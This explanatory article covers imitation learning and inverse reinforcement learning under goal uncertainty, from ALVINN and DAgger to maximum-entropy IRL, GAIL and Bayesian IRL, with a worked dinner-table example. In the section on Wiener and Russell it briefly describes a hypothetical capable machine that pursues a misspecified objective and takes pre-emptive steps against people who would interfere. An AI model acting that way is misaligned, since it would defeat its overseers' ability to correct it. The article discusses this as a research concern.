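# Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning under uncertainty about goals

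## How training assumes a fixed, known objective

Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) train a machine from demonstrations instead of from a goal that its designer has written down. Demonstrations are recordings of a person or another system doing the task. In imitation learning, the machine learns from them how to act, while in IRL, an algorithm infers from them what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Researchers have applied these methods to areas such as robot arms, driving and video games.

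In most other training, a designer expresses the goal as a mathematical function, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Writing this function can be hard. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that demonstrating a task is sometimes easier or safer than encoding it in a function or letting a robot experiment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. There is also a safety concern, because the function may be wrong and a machine built to maximise it will keep doing so anyway.

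### A robot clearing a table

Suppose a household robot has to carry a stack of plates from the dinner table to the kitchen. Engineers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes are partly random. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In this example, it is whether the plates are on the table, half moved, in the kitchen or in pieces on the floor. The *actions* are to carry the whole stack at once or to carry half and come back for the rest. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. In this example, the robot drops a full stack one time in ten and never drops half a stack, and the task ends when the plates reach the kitchen or the floor.

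A *reward function* is a rule that scores each situation or action. In this house, a cleared table earns 10 and broken plates cost 20. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the *return* is the discounted total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The robot's objective is to make the expected return as high as possible. What it learns is a *policy*, a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. To compare actions, most methods use the *action value* Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

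Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, carrying the full stack is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Two trips delay the reward of 10 by one step and are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot makes two trips.

Now suppose the designer forgot to account for the plates, so that the reward function contains only the 10 for clearing the table. Carrying the full stack is now worth 9 and making two trips is still worth 8, so the robot carries the full stack and breaks the plates about one evening in ten. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the second reward function is a *proxy reward*, one that differs from the reward the household intended. The Bellman equation cannot reveal the difference because it takes R as given.

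### Where the objective enters

The same thing happens in methods that look quite different from each other, including search, the oldest of them. In a route-finding exercise by Gammelli and colleagues, a map has eight points, with a cost on each link, and the algorithm works backwards from the destination, storing the lowest-cost way to finish from every point. It finds a three-link route with a cost of 19, then a five-link route with a cost of 18, and chooses the second, which is provably the lowest-cost route. The traveller might accept one more unit of cost for a simpler journey, but the algorithm would reflect that preference only if whoever drew the map had included it in the link costs.

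In control, the designer supplies a cost function and the controller minimises it over time. The textbook's example is a shop that can stock up to two items. Each day's cost is the number of items ordered plus the square of the gap between stock and demand, and the best policy over three days is to order one item when the shelf is empty and otherwise nothing. This cost function counts one disappointed customer the same as one unsold item. If the owner minded a disappointed customer more than ten times as much as an unsold item, it would be right to order two items for an empty shelf on the last day, but the controller has no way to detect that preference.

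The objective is a little less obvious in supervised learning. The designer provides examples with correct answers and a loss function that scores errors, and training reduces the loss. If a spam filter's loss function counts every error equally, training penalizes blocking a job offer no more than letting an advertisement through.

A reinforcement learning algorithm does not need to know the transition probabilities, since the agent learns by trial and error what its actions lead to, but the reward still comes from outside, as a number after each step. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the aim as accomplishing "predefined goals or tasks". It also notes that designers often start with only a verbal description of what they want and have to turn it into a reward, as developers of language models do when they derive one from people's comparisons between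 answers.

### Wiener's warning and Russell's case

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the difficulty early, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He discussed checkers-playing machines that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and concluded that designers would not always follow a machine's reasoning in time to interfere with it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points and destroy the country it was defending.

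Wiener concluded from these cases that if people use a machine they cannot effectively stop once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". If the machine is slow and its owner is attentive, a wrong objective is only a nuisance, because the owner can correct it. Wiener's examples are parables and thought experiments, not data, but at least the bottle factory is ordinary enough to be believable.

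Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, criticizes the whole field for relying on what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. This approach rests on what one can call the *fixed-objective assumption*, that the system's objective is complete, correct and known before it acts. Russell traces the standard model to an old definition of rationality, on which an action is rational if one can expect it to achieve one's objectives. The definition suits people, who have objectives of their own, but Russell thinks applying it to machines was a mistake because a machine's objective is an imperfect written version of somebody else's.

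Russell's argument is roughly that, outside artificial settings, people have very little chance of specifying what they want completely and correctly, and that errors in the objective do more harm as machines become more capable. A more capable machine pursues the specified objective more effectively, which may include taking pre-emptive steps against anyone who would interfere. He proposes that machines instead pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and learn about them from people's choices, commands, requests and even inaction. The standard model remains a special case for tasks whose relevant objectives can be written down in full.

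According to Russell, uncertainty about the reward needs no new theory when no further evidence is available, because the robot can plan with the average reward as before. He denies that this holds when the robot can learn more. In the dinner table example, suppose the robot thinks the penalty for broken plates is equally likely to be 20 or 0. With the average penalty of 10, carrying the full stack and making two trips are both worth 8. If the robot could first ask which penalty applies, without losing any reward, it would make two trips in the careful household (worth 8) and carry the stack in the careless one (worth 9), for an average of 8.5. The extra half point is the value of asking, and it disappears once the designer replaces the two possible rewards with their average.

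Russell's claim that written objectives are usually incomplete seems hard to dispute. One can accept it without accepting his stronger claim, that the standard model makes a loss of control almost inevitable. The stronger claim rests on an argument about how very capable machines would behave, and the essay includes no measurements to support it.

The assumption long served well in settings like chess, where the rules define winning and no legal move can damage anything off the board. A program that maximises its chance of checkmate does what the organisers of a chess tournament want. In a home or on a road, people care about many things that nobody thinks to mention. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that people asked what they want from a self-driving car would answer "collision avoidance". Yet a car that puts safety above everything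 brakes so often that its passengers feel sick, and Sadigh had often sat behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. Even chess lacks a clear objective when it is played at home, since a parent who sets up a program to play against a six-year-old probably does not want it to win every game quickly.

Russell finds it surprising that AI researchers studied uncertainty about the objective so little. In the 1980s they accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, and they built probability into their systems to handle this, but they kept assuming perfect knowledge of the objective.

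### Three kinds of uncertainty about a goal

*Goal uncertainty* means that the machine does not know which objective it should serve. The term covers three situations, and evidence that resolves one may not help resolve another.

In the simplest case, the person has a definite goal that the machine has not been given. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot at the University of Texas that watched a person lay a table. After the person placed a fork to the left of a plate, the robot's software could not determine whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot. A few more demonstrations, with the plate elsewhere, settled it. More data can resolve this kind of uncertainty, provided that the data vary in the right way.

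Sometimes the machine doesn't know how what a person wants relates to what the person does. Its assumption about this link is called a *human model*. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that leads to a forced defeat. A machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that the player wanted to lose, and more such games would only strengthen that wrong conclusion. Human models can also fail in less obvious ways. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier attempts to model human error take the person's policy to be constant over time, whereas real people are often still learning. Someone new to a kitchen may carry all the plates in one stack every night until the first accident, then make two trips from then on. Their behaviour has changed, even though they dislike breaking plates no more than they did before.

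The hardest case is a person who has no complete or stable goal. Preferences change with experience, so a machine built to help someone over many years has to serve their current preferences, their later ones, or some compromise between them. Russell adds that a machine might gradually shift a person's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has one at all. Most of the mathematics of goal inference deals with the first kind. The paper also objects that IRL turns a description of how people act into a standard for how a machine should act, a step that no number of observations can justify.

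### From behaviour back to a goal

*Behaviour cloning* treats a set of demonstrations as a supervised learning problem and trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. *Physical AI* gives the usual loss as the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation and action, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. The resulting policy contains no explicit goal, but training still assumes a fixed objective to some extent, since the designer has fixed the objective of matching the demonstrator.

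*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour. Researchers call it *apprenticeship learning* when the purpose is to use that reward to obtain a policy. Inferring the reward can help when circumstances change. Suppose that the person in the example always makes two trips, but the robot never drops anything. A cloned policy still makes two trips, whereas a robot that has correctly inferred the reward works out that carrying the full stack is now worth 10, compared with 8 for two trips, so it carries everything at once.

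To infer a reward while keeping track of doubt, one can use Bayes' rule. Let R be a candidate reward function and D the observed behaviour. Then

P(R|D) = P(D|R) × P(R) / P(D)

Here P(R) is the *prior*, the probability given to the candidate before anyone observes the behaviour, and P(D|R) is the probability that a person with reward R would behave that way. P(D) is the sum of P(D|R) × P(R) over all the candidates, which makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the candidate after the evidence. The human model is part of P(D|R), so a mistake about how people act directly affects the conclusion about what they want. The rule assigns probability only to the listed candidates, so if the person has no stable reward function, none of the candidates is correct.

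The most common human model is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes better actions exponentially more likely but allows for mistakes:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and Q is the action value under the candidate reward. The number β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. The choice is random at β = 0, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best action. For example, suppose a person has the same odds of dropping plates as the original robot but minds breakages, so that two trips are worth 8 and the full stack 7. This person makes two trips 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Only the product of β and Q matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β.

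β also controls how much a machine concludes from each action. Suppose that the robot starts out undecided between a careful owner and one who does not mind breakages, for whom the full stack is worth 9 and two trips 8. It sees the owner make two trips. With β = 1, the probability of a careful owner rises from 50% to 73%, and after a second such evening to 88%. With β = 5 it jumps past 99% on the first evening, even if the owner made two trips only because the phone rang. With β = 0 the robot learns nothing, however long it watches.

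The formula also assumes that the worse a mistake is, the rarer it is. Russell's chess player does not fit this assumption well. The player made the worst kind of mistake, a move that lost the game, because the loss was too far ahead to see.

In a partially observed decision problem, the agent cannot see the whole state, so it acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states that it updates after each observation. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that this belief retains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. The hidden part of the state can be a person's unknown reward, as in assistance games, where the person and the machine share a reward that only the person knows at the start.

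## Copying an expert and inferring the expert's reward, from 1989

### A van that learned to steer

Behaviour cloning had its first well-known success in driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network's main input was a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, and it also took readings from a laser range finder. A single hidden layer of 29 units connected these inputs to 45 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right.

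Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images, drawn by a program he wrote, rather than on data from a human driver. The correct answer for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the images, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90% of the time on new artificial images. It drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through the campus woods in sunny autumn weather. Another CMU group had driven the same course at twice that speed with hand-built image processing, but such systems took many months to develop and tune, while the network trained in half an hour.

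A year later, a person could teach the network by driving. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that it learned in under five minutes from a human driver's responses and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Learning from a human created a new problem, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and the recordings never show how to get back there. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be off course. The software then adjusted the driver's steering direction to bring the van back. This turned each image into fifteen examples, fourteen of which showed how to recover.

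The trick works because it is easy to calculate how a road looks from half a metre to the side and how to steer back from there. For most tasks, nobody has such a formula. The original network also had trouble at forks in the road, where it could output two very different directions, one for each branch, and the steering often swung between them. Training on more images of forks would not have fixed this, because a camera image does not show where the driver wants to go. From 2019, researchers studied the general case, in which the demonstrator has a goal that the imitator cannot see.

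### Why small errors add up

Supervised learning theory assumes that the examples a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. A spam filter roughly satisfies this assumption because its classification of one message does not change the next, but a policy violates it because its actions determine its next inputs.

Suppose that a cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, and that a task lasts T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. If errors had no after-effects, the policy would make about Tε of them. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is one mistake per run. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established a much weaker guarantee:

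cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the policy has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path for the first time. After that, it may face situations it has never seen, where nothing limits its error rate, and it can lose up to one unit on each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the three numbers gives T × ε × T. In the example this is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is the most the policy can lose in 100 steps, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

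The damage depends on the task. On a road along a cliff, the first mistake puts the car over the edge, and every step from then on costs 1. The expected cost over 100 steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ, or about 37, compared with 1 if mistakes had no after-effects. The expected cost is only 0.53 over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the cost. The damage is smaller when a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own last prediction as input, and a second mistake can cancel the first. With the same numbers, the program is still expected to make about 29 mistakes. On a wide, flat field that looks the same everywhere, a cloned driver might do no worse than Tε.

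### Asking the expert again

The obvious remedy is to collect training data in the situations the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. Then the cloned policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats the process with that policy driving. In early rounds the expert can take the controls some of the time, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations that later policies will never meet.

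The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. In DAgger, the loss in each round measures disagreement with the expert in the situations that the current policy visits. If the average over the rounds is low, at least one of the policies must have a low loss in its own situations, which is exactly what behaviour cloning fails to ensure. For that policy,

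cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When u = 1, the middle term in the example falls from 100 to 1.

This result requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also needs a no-regret learner, which Ross and colleagues obtain by assuming a strongly convex loss function. In addition, ε now means the error of the best available policy on all the data collected, including situations near the edge of the road, and a simple policy that achieves 0.01 on ordinary driving may not achieve it on this wider set. Finally, u is small only if mistakes are reversible, because asking the expert what to do after a mistake does not undo it. On the cliff road u can be as large as T, and the bound is then T²ε again.

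Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear model learned it from the screen image. With ordinary cloning, extra laps of demonstration made no difference because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, puts cloning's failures at three to four per lap. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell off. An earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

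In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because no demonstration had started from that position. DAgger's best version travelled 3,030 units per stage on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. In a third test, on handwriting, DAgger improved only slightly on cloning, recognising 85.5% of letters compared with 83.6%. The previous guess was only a small part of the input for each new letter, and compounding error does the most harm where actions strongly influence what comes next.

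DAgger requires the expert to keep naming the right action while the learner is driving. The learner also has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them, which is harmless in a video game but expensive in a van. DAgger also cannot supply information that the policy lacks. Bagnell reports that a drone trained this way flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot, but sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

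### From copying actions to explaining them

Some tasks require planning ahead as well as reacting to the current image. Bagnell's example is Crusher, a large off-road robot that typically travelled between half a kilometre and ten kilometres from one human-provided waypoint to the next. Its planner needed a cost for every patch of ground. The code that assigned these costs required more changes and engineering effort than any other, since nobody knows offhand how many metres of grass the robot should cross to avoid one metre of bush. An expert driver makes such trade-offs without stating them, so one can try to infer the costs from the driving.

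The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked a version of this question in 1964. He considered a controller whose output is a linear function of the system's state, and asked whether it is optimal for some cost function. Bagnell describes this as the start of *inverse optimal control*. He prefers that name to inverse reinforcement learning because the methods usually assume that the learner already knows how the world responds to actions, which a reinforcement learning algorithm has to find out. Russell introduced IRL as a machine learning question in 1998. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues write in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the two questions are essentially the same, though separate communities have worked on them with different methods.

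Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, addressed the simplest case of the problem. They assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally and that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy and all the transition probabilities. There are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state, so it can be written as a list R with one number per state. The actions in each state are numbered so that the demonstrator always takes action 1. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ is the table under another action a.

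The value of each state, if the demonstrator carries on as observed, is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

V = R + γP₁V

Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Taking action a once and then returning to the usual policy is worth R + γPₐV. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation helps in any state, that is, when R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₐV for every action a. The R on both sides cancels and so does the γ, which leaves (P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0. Inserting the expression for V gives the theorem:

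(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The inequality has to hold in every entry. Any reward that satisfies it makes the observed behaviour optimal, and no other reward does.

R = 0 satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then zero. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the observed one. A reward of 7 in every state also satisfies the condition, since no action is then better than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell recognised in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, and that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

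The dinner table example shows how many rewards remain possible. Suppose that the owner always makes two trips, that a full stack still falls one time in ten, and that γ is still 0.8. Let k be the reward when the plates reach the kitchen and p the penalty when they break. Two trips are worth 0.8k and the full stack 0.9k − 0.1p, so the theorem requires 0.8k ≥ 0.9k − 0.1p, or p ≥ k. An observer who watches the owner for years learns only that breaking the plates is at least as bad as clearing the table is good. The penalty could be 10 or 10 million. The inequality even allows k = −5 and p = 0, which would describe an owner who dislikes a cleared table and makes two trips to delay it.

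### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell therefore needed rules for choosing one reward from the many that fit. They preferred rewards that make the demonstrator's action clearly better than the next best one, and among those they preferred rewards that are small or zero in most states. As a formula, their method maximises

(sum over states of the gap between action 1 and the best alternative) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)

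subject to the theorem's inequalities and to an upper limit on the size of each reward. Without the limit, one could double every reward and double the gap for ever. The number λ sets how strongly the method favours zeros. The constraints are linear in R, and with a few auxiliary variables so is the objective, which makes the whole problem a *linear program*, a type that standard software solves quickly.

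These rules are conventions for breaking ties, and they can break them badly. Suppose the dinner-table example has a third unknown, a reward h for the moment when half the plates have moved. The gap in favour of two trips is now proportional to h + 0.1p − 0.1k. With λ = 0.5 and a limit of 20 on each reward, the best solution is h = 20 with everything else at zero, because a point of h widens the gap ten times as much as a point of p or k. This solution implies that the owner values only having half the plates moved. It explains the observed behaviour, but a robot that relied on it in another kitchen could do odd things. More varied evidence would rule it out, such as seeing that the owner could have stopped halfway and never did.

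The method also requires knowing the demonstrator's policy in every state, while in practice one has only a few recordings. Ng and Russell gave a third algorithm for that case. Four years later, Ng and a doctoral student, Pieter Abbeel, stopped trying to remove the ambiguity about the reward.

### Matching what the expert accumulates

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) begin with highway driving. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state a reward function for driving well. They were more confident about what it would depend on, such as collisions, lanes and the distance to the next car. So they assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state, each between 0 and 1, and w lists their unknown weights, whose absolute values add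 up to at most 1.

Under this assumption one can summarise a whole policy by its *feature expectations* μ, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. The value of the policy is then

expected total of γᵗ(w · φ(sₜ)) = w · (expected total of γᵗφ(sₜ)) = w · μ

Now suppose that a learner's feature expectations μ lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. (This ε is a distance, unrelated to the error rate above.) The difference in value is

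|w · μ_E − w · μ| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The result holds for every permitted w, including the true one, so the learner does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard without finding out what that standard is. In the dinner table example, the owner accumulates 0.8 of "table cleared" and 0 of "plates broken". A robot with the same two totals satisfies the owner equally well whether the penalty for a breakage is 20 or 20,000.

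To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the expert's reward exceeds that policy's by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to a list. It then looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list, and repeats these steps until no weights give a margin of more than ε. The designer can inspect the list and choose a policy, or have the machine pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the average feature totals match the expert's.

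Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds this process takes depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The same is true of the number of demonstrations that suffices, though the bound is very cautious. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 on a scale where totals reach 10, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than programs that copied actions directly needed.

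In the driving experiment, one of the two authors drove for two minutes in a simulator, at a fixed 56 miles per hour on a highway where all other cars were slower. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road (three lanes and the ground on either side), and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. The driver demonstrated five styles, some deliberately terrible. After 30 rounds for each style, the researchers picked a policy by looking at the results. The table shows some of the feature totals, scaled to read as shares of the drive.

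| Style demonstrated | Collisions, shown / learned | Right lane, shown / learned | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Off-road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.108 |
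| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.009 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learned policies reproduced all five styles. They had no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence is that the totals and videos are similar. The inferred weights mostly make sense. The collision weight is near zero for the driver who ignored other cars, although this driver hit about as many as the one who aimed at cars from the roadside. But in the first style, the driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, and the inferred weights are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077 respectively. The policy is about right even though this part of the reward is wrong, which is consistent with the theory.

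A learner that matches the expert's feature totals without learning the true reward can miss better behavior. A robot that never drops anything would carry the full stack at once if it knew the owner's reward, but if it only matches the owner's feature totals, it still makes two trips, because two trips produce the total of 0.8. Feature matching also copies a demonstrator's results even when they are poor. In 2007 Syed and Schapire showed that a learner can sometimes outperform a poor demonstrator, provided that the designer knows in advance which features are good and which are bad.

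Bagnell and Nathan Ratliff also gave up on the true reward, but for a different reason. They did not assume that the teacher optimises anything, and looked only for costs that make a planner's route agree with the teacher's. At first the cost is the same everywhere, so the planner's first route is a straight line. The algorithm then raises the cost of features found where the plan went but the teacher did not, lowers the cost of features found where only the teacher went, and plans again. In Bagnell's illustration, the second plan avoids a bush but runs over a rock, which later rounds correct. Roboticists used this kind of method for outdoor navigation and to choose footholds for a small four-legged robot on rough ground.

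### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature totals, so feature matching doesn't determine which one to choose. Real demonstrators are also inconsistent. A taxi driver may take two routes between the same places on the same day, and any reward that makes one route strictly better makes the other a mistake. Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey addressed both problems in 2008 with *maximum-entropy IRL*. Shkurti explains the method in a university lecture, *Learning Reward Functions*.

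The *entropy* of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is. The method considers all probability distributions over complete routes τ whose average feature totals equal those in the demonstrations, and selects the one with the highest entropy. It thus commits itself to nothing beyond the observed totals. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of a route. With a multiplier w for the matching condition and a constant c for the condition that probabilities add up to one, setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + c = 0. Hence

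p(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all routes. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. If one route scores a point less than another, it is e⁻¹ or 0.37 times as likely.

To find w, the algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrated routes. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

(average feature totals in the demonstrations) − (expected feature totals under the model)

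If the drivers use highways more than the model predicts, the weight on highways goes up. The adjustment stops when the model's totals match the drivers', so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. In deterministic environments, the search also can't get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the best solution. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical, but a step-by-step calculation gives the expected number of visits to each state.

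The formula resembles the Boltzmann model of human choice, but it applies to entire routes instead of single actions. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. A model that applies Boltzmann rationality at each junction, using the best reward still attainable, gives each of the two possible first roads 50%. The separate route therefore gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, only because of where the roads divide. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The Boltzmann model remained useful in Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007 to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

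Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the streets of Pittsburgh, using a map with more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Their demonstrations were GPS records of taxis, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours, which they divided into 13,000 trips. They described each route with 22 features, such as the type of road, the speed and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that the feature weights were the same for every destination, so they could estimate a single set of weights from all the trips. To keep the computation manageable, they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. Shkurti credits the method with the best performance of its time for rewards that are linear in the features.

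The same model can guess where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a destination, given the route so far, is proportional to

P(destination) × Z(from here to the destination) / Z(from the start to the destination)

where each Z sums exp(w · f(τ)) over the routes between two points. A destination becomes less likely when the driver has moved away from it, because the routes that remain are worse than those available at the start. The researchers tested this with five possible destinations. It is a small, working example of inferring an unknown goal from behaviour, and it succeeds partly because the map supplies the complete list of goals.

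Maximum-entropy IRL assumed known transition probabilities and a linear reward, and it had to solve a planning problem each time it adjusted the weights. Its basic form also suited only worlds in which actions have deterministic outcomes. Ziebart later extended it to random outcomes with *causal* entropy, which prevents the modelled choices from depending on events that have not happened yet. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that economists had arrived at the same equations through models of repeated choice, in which people do optimise, but random influences that the observer cannot see affect each option.

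### Adversarial imitation and Google Maps

The gradient in maximum-entropy IRL compares the expert's behaviour with the current model's and raises the reward wherever the expert goes more often. In 2016 researchers began to use neural networks for this comparison. *Guided cost learning* replaced the weighted sum of features with a network and estimated Z from sample runs of a policy that improved alongside the reward, so it did not need the transition probabilities. In the same year Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which they derived from the causal-entropy version. In GAIL, one network learns to distinguish the expert's situations and actions from the learner's. The learner's policy then gets a reward for actions that this classifier mistakes for the expert's, the classifier trains again on the new behaviour, and the two steps repeat. Abbeel and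 Ng's algorithm had the same structure, but it searched for weights that favour the expert instead of training a classifier.

GAIL has had many successors, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat adversarial methods as one of the two main branches of imitation from recorded actions, alongside behaviour cloning. In GAIL the reward is only a tool for training. If the imitation becomes perfect, the best possible classifier assigns a probability of one half everywhere, so it contains no information about what the expert wanted. Later variants try to recover the reward as well, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that they need strong conditions, such as deterministic action outcomes and rewards that depend only on the state.

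In practice, inferred rewards have gone furthest in route planning. In 2023 Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to navigation in Google Maps, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a success "on a global scale". Bajgar and colleagues also cite work on self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic, but say that such large applications generally learn only a *point estimate*, a single best guess at the reward with no measure of uncertainty.

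A point estimate suits this domain because the map already contains the possible actions and their results, and the user types in the destination. Many people also make the same kind of choice every day, so the data cover most situations where anyone will use the reward. An error usually delays the driver by a few minutes, and drivers can ignore suggestions they dislike. The deployment therefore shows that one estimated reward can be good enough to rank routes. It is much weaker evidence that the estimate captures what drivers care about, because any reward that ranks the usual routes correctly would work equally well.

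Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons for wanting more than a single guess at the reward when the robot will act in a new setting. Several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well no matter how many demonstrations there are, and in practice there are never very many. In the dinner table example, a robot that settles on p = 10 when it knows only that p ≥ 10 will behave well in the kitchen where it watched the owner. But if it is given heavier plates, which it drops more often, whether it should carry them at all depends on how large p is.

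## Planning with a probability distribution over rewards, from 2007

A robot can consider every penalty for broken plates that fits what it has observed and give each one a probability, rather than choosing a single penalty. Ramachandran and Amir showed how to do this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The robot can then use this distribution to calculate how badly things might go with the heavier plates. What it should do with the result depends on whether it can still learn more and how much risk its designer accepts.

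### Updating a set of possible rewards

The method starts with a prior over reward functions. A designer with no specific knowledge of the rewards can use a uniform prior between two limits. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated around zero is better. The prior can also link the rewards of different states. In an adventure game, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has picked up the treasure, so the locked and unlocked states should then have similar rewards.

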